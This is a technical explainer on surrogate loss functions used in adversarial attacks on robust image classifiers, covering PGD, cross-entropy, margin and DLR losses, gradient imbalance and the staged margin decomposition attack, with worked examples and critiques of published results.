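# Decomposed loss objectives in adversarial attacks on robust classifiers

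## What an attack on a classifier maximises, and how that objective can be split

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. If z_i is the logit of class i and y is the true class, the classifier is right when z_y exceeds every other logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p_i = e^(z_i) / (sum over all classes j of e^(z_j)), without changing their order.

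Szegedy and colleagues found, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), that an imperceptible but carefully chosen change to a picture could arbitrarily alter the prediction of a network that does well on ordinary pictures. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave a simple explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, an attacker can raise the score by εmn by moving every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The total increase can be large even when ε is small, because n runs to thousands and every change raises the score.

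The limit ε is the perturbation bound. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines a valid adversarial example as an input that lies within distance ε of a natural one and that the classifier gets wrong. For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any one pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, the bound is usually 8/255, which lets each colour value move by up to eight of its 255 steps. The definition assumes that a change this small cannot alter what the picture shows. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers need not respect such a limit, but they defend it because it makes robustness well defined and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

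The most successful defence has been adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it the right answers on the attacked pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form on handwritten digits, and the error rate under their one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) stated the aim as two nested problems. The inner problem is an attack, which finds the change to each picture, within the bound, that causes the largest loss. The outer problem is to choose the network's weights to minimise the average of these largest losses. Whoever later tests the finished network has to solve the inner problem again.

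### Why a failed attack can only overstate robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier still gets right after an attack. An evaluator wants to know something slightly different, the share of pictures for which no adversarial example exists within the bound. Carlini and colleagues note that computing worst-case robustness exactly is usually intractable. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe two alternatives, proving a lower bound on robustness or building attacks that establish an upper bound. Proofs are sound but much harder to produce, so most evaluations rely on attacks.

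The robust accuracy measured by an attack is an upper bound on the true value, because the images an attack breaks are always a subset of those that can be broken. Each success can be verified by measuring the returned image's distance from the original and running it through the classifier once. If the distance is within ε and the prediction is wrong, the image is an adversarial example, however the attack found it. When an attack fails, there may be no adversarial example, or the search may have missed one. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) addresses this ambiguity by proposing a test that plants a known weakness in the defence and checks whether the attack finds it.

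Image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, but attacks compute with fractions, and rounding can undo a very small perturbation. The check for success therefore has to come after rounding, as it did in Carlini and Wagner's work.

Better attacks lower the estimate of a network's robust accuracy, bringing it closer to the true value. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy for their CIFAR-10 network under the strongest attacks they had, and invited others to attack it in a public challenge. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, lowered the figure for the challenge network to 44.03%. If an evaluator counts an image as broken when any one of several attacks succeeds on it, an additional attack either lowers the estimate or leaves it unchanged. The evaluator can therefore try unusual objectives, because a bad one wastes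 computation but cannot produce a false adversarial example.

### Projected gradient descent

Whether the classifier gets a picture wrong is a yes-or-no question, and a function with only two values has no slope to follow. Attacks therefore maximise a surrogate loss, a differentiable function of the logits that stands in for the question. The standard procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs. It assumes that the evaluator has full access to the network and can compute the gradient ∇L, a list of how fast the loss L changes with each pixel. One update reads

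x_new = Proj( x + α · sign(∇L(x)) )

The evaluator runs the current image x through the network, computes the loss, and backpropagates to get the gradient. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction for each pixel, up or down. Under a per-pixel limit, this is the best use of a small step because each pixel then raises the loss as much as the limit allows. The step size α sets how far each pixel moves. The projection, Proj, returns any pixel more than ε from its original value to the edge of the allowed range, and any value below black or above white to a valid one.

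A run repeats this update for a fixed number of steps, often 100, from a starting point usually drawn at random within the bound. The loss surface has many local peaks, so the outcome can depend on the starting point, and evaluators repeat the attack from several of them. Each run is called a restart. Each step takes one gradient evaluation (one forward and one backward pass), so 100 steps with five restarts take 500 gradient evaluations per picture.

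The step size matters a good deal. Gowal and colleagues found that the common recipe, a constant step of about ε/10 on the cross-entropy loss, was suboptimal on every dataset and model they tried. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies the fixed step and the cross-entropy loss as two separate reasons why PGD can overestimate robustness. It replaces the fixed step with Auto-PGD, which starts with a step of 2ε and halves it when progress stalls.

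Gowal and colleagues' general version of the algorithm uses a surrogate loss to guide the search and a separate yes-or-no error to determine whether a point counts as a success. An evaluator can change the surrogate loss between restarts or in the middle of a run without changing what counts as a success.

### Three surrogate losses

Three losses account for most of the literature. The cross-entropy loss is the one that developers normally train classifiers with:

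cross-entropy = −log p_y = −z_y + log(sum over all j of e^(z_j))

The margin loss compares the true class with its nearest rival. With z_max for the highest wrong-class logit,

margin = z_max − z_y

The difference of logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein introduced, divides the margin by another gap. Sort the logits in descending order and call the largest z_π1 and the third-largest z_π3. Then

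DLR = −(z_y − z_max) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) contains this formula with a plus sign in the numerator where there should be a minus, so a reader who copies that version will implement a different loss.

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives the logits (3, 1, 0.5) and the first class is the true one. The probabilities are about 0.821, 0.111 and 0.067. Cross-entropy is −log 0.821, or about 0.197. The margin is 1 − 3 = −2. DLR is −(3 − 1)/(3 − 0.5) = −0.8. DLR always lies between −1 and 0 for a picture that the classifier gets right, so this range can be used to test an implementation. The misprinted formula, for example, gives −1.6 here, which is outside the range.

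The margin loss is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. As Croce and Hein observe, if an adversarial example exists, the maximum margin loss within the bound is positive. An attack on the margin can still fail, but only because its gradient steps led to a lower peak. This is also true of DLR, which has the same sign as the margin. The division in DLR makes it independent of the logits' scale. Doubling every logit doubles the margin but leaves the predictions and DLR unchanged.

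A further defect of cross-entropy is that the input that maximises it may still be classified correctly. Cross-entropy depends only on p_y, the probability of the true class, while the prediction depends on whether another class has a higher probability. The classification must be correct if p_y is above 1/2 and wrong if p_y is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes. Between those values it can be either, so with ten classes, a cross-entropy between 0.69 and 2.30 does not determine whether the input is misclassified.

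*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates this with two constructed outputs. In the first, the probabilities are nearly equal and the true class is barely ahead, so the classification is correct. In the second, two classes share almost all the probability and the true class is barely behind, so the classification is wrong. With ten classes and a lead or deficit of 0.01, cross-entropy is about 2.21 for the first output and 0.71 for the second. An attack that perfectly maximised cross-entropy over these two outputs would therefore return the correct one and report failure.

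A similar problem also occurs with real images. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025) reports two perturbed versions of the same CIFAR-10 image. The classifier labels the first correctly, with a cross-entropy of 1.196 and 30.25% probability on the true label. It mislabels the second, even though the cross-entropy is lower, at 1.057, and the true label has a higher probability, 34.74%. A single pair cannot show how often this occurs.

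This bears on a well-known argument for relying on PGD. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures and found that the final cross-entropy values were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attack using only gradients would not find significantly better local maxima than PGD does. But a classifier can make different predictions at two points with almost the same cross-entropy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that more restarts will not find a much higher cross-entropy, but it leaves open whether another loss would find an error.

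The loss values an attack reaches are also a poor basis for comparing models, whichever loss it uses. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) proved that worst-case loss is certain to rank classifiers in the same order as robust accuracy only if, for each label, the loss has one constant value for correct predictions and a higher constant value for incorrect ones. Such a loss is flat almost everywhere, so gradient ascent cannot use it. They also showed that with cross-entropy, margin or DLR loss, a classifier with almost no robust accuracy can have a lower worst-case loss than one with perfect robust accuracy. The surrogate loss is therefore useful for guiding the attack, but the result to report is the number of errors.

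### What the cross-entropy gradient adds together

The three losses send PGD in different directions, and a short derivation shows how. Differentiating cross-entropy with respect to the pixels gives

∇(cross-entropy) = −∇z_y + (sum over all j of p_j ∇z_j)

The true class appears twice on the right, once with weight −1 and once with weight p_y. Collecting those terms leaves −(1 − p_y)∇z_y plus the sum over the wrong classes of p_i ∇z_i. The probabilities add up to one, so 1 − p_y is itself the sum of the wrong-class probabilities, and each of them can take its own share of ∇z_y:

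∇(cross-entropy) = sum over wrong classes i of p_i ∇(z_i − z_y)

Each logit difference z_i − z_y is the amount by which the logit of wrong class i exceeds that of the true class y. The cross-entropy gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the directions towards all the wrong classes, where each weight is the probability the classifier assigns to that class. The margin gradient uses only the direction towards the wrong class with the largest logit.

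With two classes there is only one wrong class and nothing to blend. Le and colleagues write the two-class losses in terms of t, the lead of the true class: the margin is −t and cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−t)). Both rise as t falls. The cross-entropy gradient is the margin gradient times the positive number p_i, and multiplying by a positive number changes no signs. Signed PGD therefore takes exactly the same steps on either loss, given the same start and step size. (DLR needs a third logit, so it does not apply.)

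The exception occurs when p_i becomes so small that the computer stores it as zero. The cross-entropy gradient then vanishes and the attack stops making progress, while the margin gradient is unaffected. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) identify this underflow and rounding as a key source of error in cross-entropy attacks.

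The argument also depends on the sign step, which implementations do not always include. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examines a defence whose evaluation used both losses but left the sign out of the code. At a bound of 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time on cross-entropy and over 32% of the time on the margin. Without the sign, the length of the gradient sets the length of the step, and the length of the cross-entropy gradient can vary by several orders of magnitude, so the gap is not clear evidence for the margin. The experiment that made the margin loss popular calls for similar caution. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives and found cross-entropy the worst, but they were minimising the size of the perturbation and the loss together. They attributed the poor result to the difficulty of balancing the two, which PGD with a fixed bound does not need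 to do.

With three or more classes the losses really do part ways. For the logits (3, 1, 0.5), each gradient is a weighted sum of the same two directions:

| Loss | Value | Weight on ∇(z_2 − z_1) | Weight on ∇(z_3 − z_1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.197 | 0.111 | 0.067 |
| Margin | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| DLR | −0.8 | 0.4 | −0.32 |

Signed PGD depends only on the signs and proportions of the weights. Cross-entropy gives the trailing class 60% as much weight as the leading one. DLR gives the trailing class negative weight, because lowering its logit, the third largest, increases the denominator and brings the ratio closer to zero.

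Suppose that brightening one pixel raises z_2 − z_1 at a rate of 0.5 and lowers z_3 − z_1 at a rate of 1. The cross-entropy gradient for that pixel is 0.111 × 0.5 − 0.067 × 1, or about −0.012, so PGD on cross-entropy darkens it. The margin and DLR gradients are 0.5 and 0.52, so PGD on either loss brightens it. If brightening raised z_3 − z_1 at a rate of 1 instead of lowering it, PGD on cross-entropy or the margin would brighten the pixel, while PGD on DLR would darken it because the DLR gradient would be −0.12.

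*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off between cross-entropy and the margin. Cross-entropy lets the search explore several wrong classes at once but makes it hard to concentrate on any of them, whereas the margin follows the leading wrong class and leaves out the rest. It is not obvious which serves an attacker better, because the attack may not be able to reach the leading class within the perturbation bound. Concentrating on that class helps when it is reachable, but is a mistake when only another class is.

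Antoniou and colleagues ran signed PGD with each loss for 100 steps, without restarts, on 25 robust models. The margin gave a lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy on 22 models, a higher one on two, and the same on one. The largest gap was on a CIFAR-10 model that kept 66.67% accuracy under cross-entropy and 60.40% under the margin, so an evaluator using only cross-entropy would have overstated its robustness by more than six points. DLR was slightly weaker than the margin on all 25 models. Croce and Hein tested a different set of models, including several defences with misleading gradients, and found the margin up to 21 points worse than DLR on individual models and never more than 5 points better. The best loss evidently depends on the model, and an evaluator does not know it in advance.

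### Three ways to split the objective

An evaluator can split the attack objective into parts and optimise those instead of relying on a single loss. There are three established ways to do this.

The first way to split the objective is by term. The margin loss is the sum of two terms, z_max and −z_y. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) maximises one of them alone before maximising the full margin loss, because the gradient of one term may outweigh the other's and send the search in the wrong direction.

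The objective can also be split by wrong class, since the margin is the largest of the logit differences z_t − z_y over the wrong classes t. Gowal and colleagues run a separate attack for each wrong class, so that they also target classes whose difference is not the largest at the starting point.

Splitting by stage divides the attack's steps between losses and keeps each loss whole. Antoniou and colleagues first maximise one loss, such as cross-entropy, then switch to another, such as the margin or DLR loss, and continue from the perturbation reached so far.

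## Testing whether one term of the loss misleads the attack

The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of the gradients of its two terms, z_max and −z_y. Where these gradients have opposite signs at a pixel, the larger one determines which way the attack moves that pixel. Ma and colleagues call the gradients imbalanced when one term outweighs the other and sends the attack in a poor direction. Unequal gradients harm the attack only when the misclassified inputs within the perturbation bound lie in the direction of the smaller gradient.

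### A one-dimensional example

Ma and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sketch of a classifier that has one input and two classes. The functions below behave much like those in the sketch. The true class is 1, the attack starts at x = 0 and the bound is 2, so x can range from −2 to 2.

z_2 = 1 − 0.5x

z_1 = 4 + 2x up to x = −0.5, then 2 − 2x up to x = 0.25, then 1.5

| x | z_1 | z_2 | Margin (z_2 − z_1) |
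|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −1.25 | 1.5 | 1.625 | 0.125 |
| −0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | −1.75 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.875 | −0.625 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

At the start, moving right raises −z_1 at a rate of 2 and lowers z_2 at a rate of 0.5, so the margin rises at a rate of 1.5. An attack on the margin with steps of 0.25 reaches x = 0.25 after one step. Further right, z_1 is flat and the margin falls, so the attack hovers around 0.25 until its steps run out. The classifier is still correct there. An attack on −z_1 alone also moves right and stops where z_1 becomes flat, because its gradient is then zero.

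The errors are on the other side, where x is below −1.2. An attack on z_2 alone moves left at every step and reaches an error on its fifth step, at x = −1.25. It passes through x = −0.5, where the margin is lower than at the start. An attack that starts at 0 and increases the margin in small steps cannot cross that dip.

The margin attack could still succeed with a different starting point or step size. To the left of −0.5, both terms point left, so a margin attack that starts there finds the error. A uniformly random start falls there 37.5% of the time. A step of 4, twice the bound, also works. The first step takes x to the right-hand limit at 2, and the second takes it to −2, where the classifier is wrong. Splitting the loss is therefore one of several remedies in this example.

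The gradients at the starting point also cannot show that there is a problem. If z_1 kept falling as 2 − 2x beyond 0.25, the gradients at x = 0 would be the same, but the margin attack would succeed on its third step, at x = 0.75.

### The gradient imbalance ratio

A real image has thousands of inputs, and the two terms may conflict at some of them and agree at others. Ma and colleagues therefore defined a gradient imbalance ratio (GIR), which an evaluator can compute for one image as follows:

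1. Compute the gradient of z_max and the gradient of −z_y with respect to every pixel value.
2. Keep only the pixels where the two gradients have opposite signs.
3. Divide these pixels into those where the gradient of z_max is larger in size and those where the gradient of −z_y is larger.
4. Within each group, add the two gradients at each pixel, and total the absolute values of the results. Call the totals r_1 and r_2.
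5. Divide the larger total by the smaller.

Suppose an image has three pixels, where the gradient of z_max is (0.4, −0.2, 0.1) and the gradient of −z_y is (−0.1, 0.9, 0.3). The gradients have opposite signs at the first two pixels. The gradient of z_max is larger in magnitude at the first, where the sum is 0.3, and the gradient of −z_y is larger at the second, where the sum is 0.7. The third pixel is excluded because the gradients have the same sign there. The GIR is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

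The GIR would be 2.3 whichever term dominated, so an evaluator should record r_1 and r_2 as well. It doesn't account for how many pixels agree, and it weights pixels by the size of their gradients, whereas signed PGD moves every pixel by the same amount. In the example, each term sets the direction of one of the two pixels on which they disagree, yet the GIR is well above 1. The ratio is infinite or undefined if either group is empty, as it always is with a single input.

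Ma and colleagues averaged the GIR over 1,000 test images and found much higher values for some defences than for an ordinary network or one trained with standard adversarial training. But the GIR does not predict how far PGD overstates robustness. Misclassification aware adversarial training (MART), which emphasises training images that the network misclassifies, has a higher GIR than sensible adversarial training (Sense), which stops perturbing a training image once its loss passes a threshold. Yet switching from PGD to Ma and colleagues' two-stage attack on the separate terms lowered MART's robust accuracy by only 4.3 points, from 55.84% to 51.50%, compared with 20.7 points for Sense, from 60.61% to 39.91%.

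Ma and colleagues' explanation is that the GIR describes one point, while the attack moves. They tracked the GIR for five images on one defence during 20 steps of PGD. It fell in the first few steps whichever loss they used, but only an attack on z_max brought it steadily towards 1. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) likewise distinguishes measurements at the starting point from what happens along the path. Its classifiers trained by reinforcement learning had smaller gradients at the start than conventionally trained ones. The direction of their gradients was also much less stable from one PGD step to the next, which a measurement at the start would have missed.

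### Running the attack on each term alone

A more direct test is to run the same attack on the full margin, z_max − z_y, and on each of its terms separately. If the attack on z_max or −z_y alone fools the classifier on more images than the attack on the margin does, the margin was a worse objective for the attack than that term.

Ma and colleagues did this with 20-step PGD on all the CIFAR-10 test images, with a bound of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. They included cross-entropy for comparison. One of the five models used standard adversarial training. The others were Sense and three defences that alter the training labels as well as the images: feature scattering (FeaScatter), bilateral adversarial training (Bilateral) and adversarial interpolation (Adv-Interp).

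On the model with standard adversarial training, each term alone was weaker than the margin, as expected, since each ignores half the objective. On the other four models, z_max alone was stronger than the margin. Cross-entropy did about as well as −z_y alone on these four models, and Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that −z_y dominates cross-entropy even more strongly. That is plausible, because cross-entropy averages the gradients of all nine wrong classes, which partly cancel when they point in different directions.

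For Adv-Interp, they also plotted the margin along a line through an image. It stayed flat in the direction that lowers z_y, the true class's logit, fastest and rose steeply in the opposite direction. The attack could therefore succeed by moving in a direction that raised z_y, because a wrong class's logit rose even more. The same happens in the one-dimensional example, where z_1 rises from 2 to 3 before the attack on z_2 succeeds.

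An evaluator can run this test with any PGD code by changing one line. The results are best compared image by image, since a term that is weaker overall may still succeed on images where the margin attack failed.

A positive result is hard to interpret because adding the same function of the input to every logit changes the gradients of z_max and −z_y but leaves the probabilities, the predictions and the margin unchanged. In the one-dimensional example, adding x to both logits changes z_2 to 1 + 0.5x, so the attack on z_2 moves right and fails, even though the classifier's predictions stay the same. The GIR has the same defect. Subtracting the average logit first removes the ambiguity, but with two classes each term is then exactly half the margin, so both terms give the same search direction. The separate terms are useful as extra search directions, but they are less reliable as evidence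 that a classifier has a particular flaw.

### Why the usual checks miss the problem

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published five warning signs in 2018 of obfuscated gradients, their term for gradients that are missing, random, or too small or large to use. An evaluator should be suspicious if a one-step attack beats an iterative one, an attack without a bound fails on some images, a larger bound does not make an attack succeed more often, an attack without gradient access beats one with it, or random sampling finds errors that PGD missed.

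Ma and colleagues looked for these signs on the four defences where z_max alone had outperformed the margin, and also tried restarts and momentum. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, converted from their reported success rates where necessary.

| Attack | Adv-Interp | FeaScatter | Bilateral | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 76.94 | 77.40 | 71.10 | 72.71 |
| PGD | 72.48 | 68.64 | 60.95 | 59.86 |
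| PGD without a bound | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transfer from another network | 89.11 | 88.89 | 90.77 | 90.10 |
| SPSA | 75.20 | 71.80 | 64.00 | 62.10 |
| PGD, 400 steps, 100 restarts | 71.64 | 67.00 | 59.61 | 58.51 |
| PGD with momentum | 73.25 | 70.79 | 51.52 | 62.41 |
| Two-stage attack on the terms | 45.07 | 42.16 | 39.39 | 39.91 |

None of the warning signs appeared. PGD beat the one-step attack on every model, and without a bound it always succeeded. For the two signs that concern the bound, Ma and colleagues ran only the unbounded attack and did not increase the bound gradually. Adversarial images made for an ordinary network lowered accuracy only a little. SPSA, which estimates the slope from the network's outputs at random nearby points, was weaker than PGD. For the last sign, they tried 100,000 random points around each of 1,000 images on which PGD had failed, and found no errors. Yet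 the two-stage attack showed that PGD had overstated robust accuracy by at least 20 points on each of these models.

The checks compare attacks with one another, which may be why they failed. The one-step attack, PGD and SPSA use the gradient in different ways, but if they maximize the same loss, they all follow its poor directions. Another experiment by Ma and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave SPSA the losses from the two-stage attack, with the same number of iterations and samples, and its success rate rose from 24.8% to 40.3% on Adv-Interp, from 28.2% to 45.6% on FeaScatter and from 37.9% to 48.8% on Sense. With those losses, SPSA beat ordinary PGD on all three models without access to gradients, which is one of the five warning signs. This is also the clearest evidence that the loss itself was at fault, because SPSA does not backpropagate through the network.

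The 100 restarts took up to 40,000 gradient evaluations per image and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.8 to 1.6 points. In the one-dimensional example, 100 random starts would almost certainly find the error. Starting points from which PGD goes the right way must therefore be far rarer in these networks, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the imbalance extends over wide regions around each image. The experiment rules out random restarts as a cure, but it doesn't test larger steps, since every restart used the same small step of 2/255, while the two-stage attack began with steps of 16/255.

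Momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps' direction, weakened the attack on three of the four models. On the fourth, Bilateral, it lowered measured robust accuracy by more than nine points. A drop that large would have given an evaluator reason to distrust the PGD result, although the estimate with momentum was still 12 points too high.

The journal article says that the restarts did not help on Bilateral, but its table shows a fall from 60.95% to 59.61%. The statement fits the earlier preprint by Ma and colleagues, where the figure was 64.08%. The article also says that the restart and momentum tests used 1,000 images, but a sample of that size could not produce a percentage such as 71.64.

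### Label smoothing as a cause

FeaScatter, Bilateral and Adv-Interp all use some form of label smoothing, which Ma and colleagues identify as a major cause of imbalanced gradients. Normally the target probability in training is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With K classes and a smoothing factor α, smoothing instead gives each wrong class a target of α/K and the true class the remainder. With ten classes and α = 0.5, the targets are 0.55 for the true class and 0.05 for each of the others.

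These targets fix the gaps between the logits. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows that the training loss is lowest when every wrong class has probability α/K. For the targets above, each wrong logit is then log(0.55/0.05), or about 2.4, below the true one. In the paper's networks, the logits ranged from about −0.3 to 2.2 with this amount of smoothing, and from −5 to 15 without any.

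The perturbation a one-step attack needs depends on both the gap between the true and wrong logits and the difference between their gradients. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) argues that smoothing is a defence because it brings the gradients closer together, so that the attack needs a larger perturbation. But smoothing also shrinks the gap between the logits, which has the opposite effect. Dividing every logit by ten, for example, would shrink both the gap and the gradient difference and leave the classifier exactly as vulnerable as before.

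Ma and colleagues argue that smoothing pushes the logits of all the wrong classes towards the same value, so they change little as the image changes. The gradient of z_max then becomes small and −z_y dominates. They tested this by training the same network with and without smoothing at α = 0.5, both on ordinary images and with standard adversarial training. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent. The last three columns are for attacks that keep the two-stage attack's step schedule but use a single loss throughout.

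| Training | PGD | Two-stage attack | z_max only | −z_y only | Margin only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary, smoothed | 7.87 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Adversarial | 47.25 | 46.31 | 61.10 | 55.07 | 48.47 |
| Adversarial, smoothed | 48.67 | 46.60 | 52.19 | 48.82 | 48.37 |

Smoothing raised the GIR of both networks, but much more for the ordinary one, which also gained an apparent robustness of 7.87% that was almost entirely false. In adversarial training, smoothing raised PGD accuracy by only 1.4 points and accuracy under the two-stage attack by 0.3, so about one point of the gain was spurious. (Readers may still see the preprint's much larger rise in PGD accuracy, from 45.32% to 51.15%.) A one-point effect cannot by itself explain why PGD overstated the robustness of FeaScatter, Bilateral and Adv-Interp by 22 to 28 points in the main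 comparison.

The single-term results in the bottom row also fit the diagnosis poorly. If smoothing made −z_y dominate and mislead the attack, z_max alone should have been the strongest of the three losses, as it was on the four defences in the earlier test. It was the weakest, leaving 52.19% of images correctly classified against 48.37% for the margin. Ma and colleagues nevertheless describe these results as consistent with the earlier test. −z_y and the margin performed almost equally, which suggests that −z_y dominated, but following it seems to have been the right choice on this network. On the ordinary network with smoothing, z_max was the strongest of the three, but it beat the margin by only 0.02 points, or about two images in 10,000.

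Results in *Guidance Through Surrogate* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2022) suggest that smoothing does the most damage in combination with weak attacks during training. Naseer and colleagues trained a small network on adversarial images made in a single step from a distant random start. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD was zero without smoothing and rose to about 75% as they increased the smoothing. Most of this effect disappeared when they made the training images with ten steps of PGD instead. This agrees with the slight effect in Ma and colleagues' experiment, which used standard adversarial training. Naseer and colleagues place FeaScatter among the defences that combine smoothing with weak training attacks.

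Their explanation is different. They argue that smoothing makes the loss surface smooth close to the training images, which suppresses the gradients an attacker needs but leaves the network vulnerable a little further away. Signed PGD discards the length of the gradient, so small gradients alone would not stop it. For their explanation to hold, the gradient directions near the image must also be wrong, and imbalance is one possible cause. Like Ma and colleagues, they report that such defences generally pass the checks for obfuscated gradients.

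### Starting points and step sizes

The experiments by Fu and colleagues point away from the loss. They trained a network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images with heavy smoothing (α = 0.9) and attacked it in several ways:

| Attack | Starting point | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 2ε, cross-entropy | Original image | 67.17 |
| PGD, cross-entropy | Random | 74.83 |
| PGD, margin | Random | 74.10 |
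| PGD, a different wrong class at each of 18 restarts | Random | 25.02 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Random | 6.86 |
| PGD, margin, 20 restarts | Output diversified | 0.15 |

Output diversified initialisation (ODI) chooses each starting point by first pushing the logits in a random direction. Adding ODI to PGD on the undivided margin loss reduced accuracy from 74.10% to 0.15% with the same number and size of steps. Auto-PGD on plain cross-entropy, which begins with large steps, was almost as effective. Fu and colleagues conclude that changing the starting point helped most, followed by taking larger steps and then by changing the loss. This ranking is only rough because the attacks used different numbers of restarts, and none used z_max or −z_y alone. But the results show that an evaluator can break a heavily smoothed network without splitting the loss.

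This network also differs from the four defences in showing two of the five warning signs. The one-step attack beat PGD, and Fu and colleagues found that adversarial images made for an ordinary network fooled this one. The usual checks would therefore have exposed its false robustness, so label smoothing does not always produce the kind that those checks miss.

ODI was also effective on the four defences. In Ma and colleagues' main comparison, it achieved between 69% and 90% of the reduction that the two-stage attack made relative to PGD. ODI changes the starting point, but Ma and colleagues point out that it also changes the balance between the terms, because it puts random weights on the logits during its first two steps. Its success therefore doesn't establish that poor starting points were most of the problem. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that changed only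 the starting point, only the step size or only the loss.

### Other training methods

Ma and colleagues suspect that three more defences cause imbalanced gradients. Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) pushes the nearest decision boundary away from each training image, which they argue tends to equalise the distances to all the wrong classes, much as smoothing does. They think the loss threshold in Sense, for example a probability of 0.7 for the true class, regularises the outputs in a similar way. JARN-AT1 trains the network's input gradients to resemble natural images, which they think leaves only the most prominent part of the gradient and shrinks the part that belongs to the wrong classes.

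These are conjectures, because Ma and colleagues report no comparison of these methods with and without the suspected cause, as they do for label smoothing. The case for Sense is the strongest of the three, since attacking it with z_max alone as the loss worked better than using the margin, and PGD overstated its robustness by more than 20 points. JARN-AT1 kept 19.36% accuracy under PGD and 17.32% under the two-stage attack, so there is little overstatement to explain. The journal version's figures for MMA are doubtful because they match those for the dynamic adversarial training defence in five of seven columns. The preprint gives MMA separate results, with 47.96% accuracy under PGD and 43.82% under the two-stage attack.

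The number of affected models depends heavily on the criterion used. The journal article reports 11 of 24, the number on which the two-stage attack beat the best other single attack by more than one point. This criterion excludes Adv-Interp, the article's main example of imbalance, because another attack did slightly better on it. It also includes several strong models for which the article suggests no cause. Ma and colleagues were more cautious in an earlier workshop paper, writing that falls of up to five points relative to PGD might come from more thorough exploration, such as extra restarts or better starting points, rather than from imbalance.

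### Other explanations since 2024

Recent work has mostly proposed other reasons for overstated robustness instead of retesting this one. Yu and colleagues trace the failure of cross-entropy attacks to floating-point error. Their upper bound on the relative error in the gradient grows as 1 − p_y shrinks, so the problem is worst when the network is nearly certain of the true class. This explanation fits smoothed networks poorly, because their training targets keep p_y well below 1. It also does not explain why the margin loss, which has no exponentials, did just as badly on Adv-Interp, where accuracy was 73.05% under PGD and 73.12% under a version of the attack with the margin loss.

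Numerical error does occur elsewhere. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examines networks that read marks on voting papers, a task with two classes. Some were so confident that the computed gradients were exactly zero, and on another network Auto-PGD did not get steadily stronger as the bound increased. An evaluator can detect the first problem by printing the gradients and the second by plotting accuracy against the bound. The gradients look normal on the four defences with suspected imbalance.

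*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* attributes overstated robustness to the mismatch between surrogate losses and the classification error. However, an attack on the margin loss misses an error only when its search fails, so imbalance between the loss terms remains a reasonable explanation for that failure.

Xie and colleagues still list imbalanced gradients among the problems that a reliable attack must handle, but their measurements suggest that the problem is now small on leading models. They attacked 29 of the top-ranked models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the two-stage attack gave a robust accuracy only 0.7 to 2.0 points lower than PGD on the margin loss. But they used a single restart. In the schedule as printed, the first restart begins with −z_y and the second with z_max, so they may never have tried starting with z_max, the term that worked best on the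 four defences.

There is no agreed procedure for telling these causes apart. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of robustness testing, classifies the understanding of gradient masking as still evolving. One of its examples is work that attributes overstated robustness in TRADES, a widely used adversarial training method, to hyperparameter choice.

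## Attacking the two terms of the margin loss in stages

Ma and colleagues call the two-stage attack from the previous section the margin decomposition (MD) attack. It is signed PGD with unusually large steps, except that the loss changes between stages.

### The procedure

With the published settings for CIFAR-10 (a bound of 8/255 and 100 steps per run), the attack on one image goes as follows:

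1. Store the original image as the best point so far.
2. Pick a starting point by moving every pixel a random amount between −ε and ε.
3. For 20 steps, follow the gradient of one term, either z_max or −z_y.
4. For the next 80 steps, follow the gradient of the full margin, z_max − z_y.
5. After every step in both stages, compute the full margin at the new point, and store the point if its margin is higher than that of the stored one.
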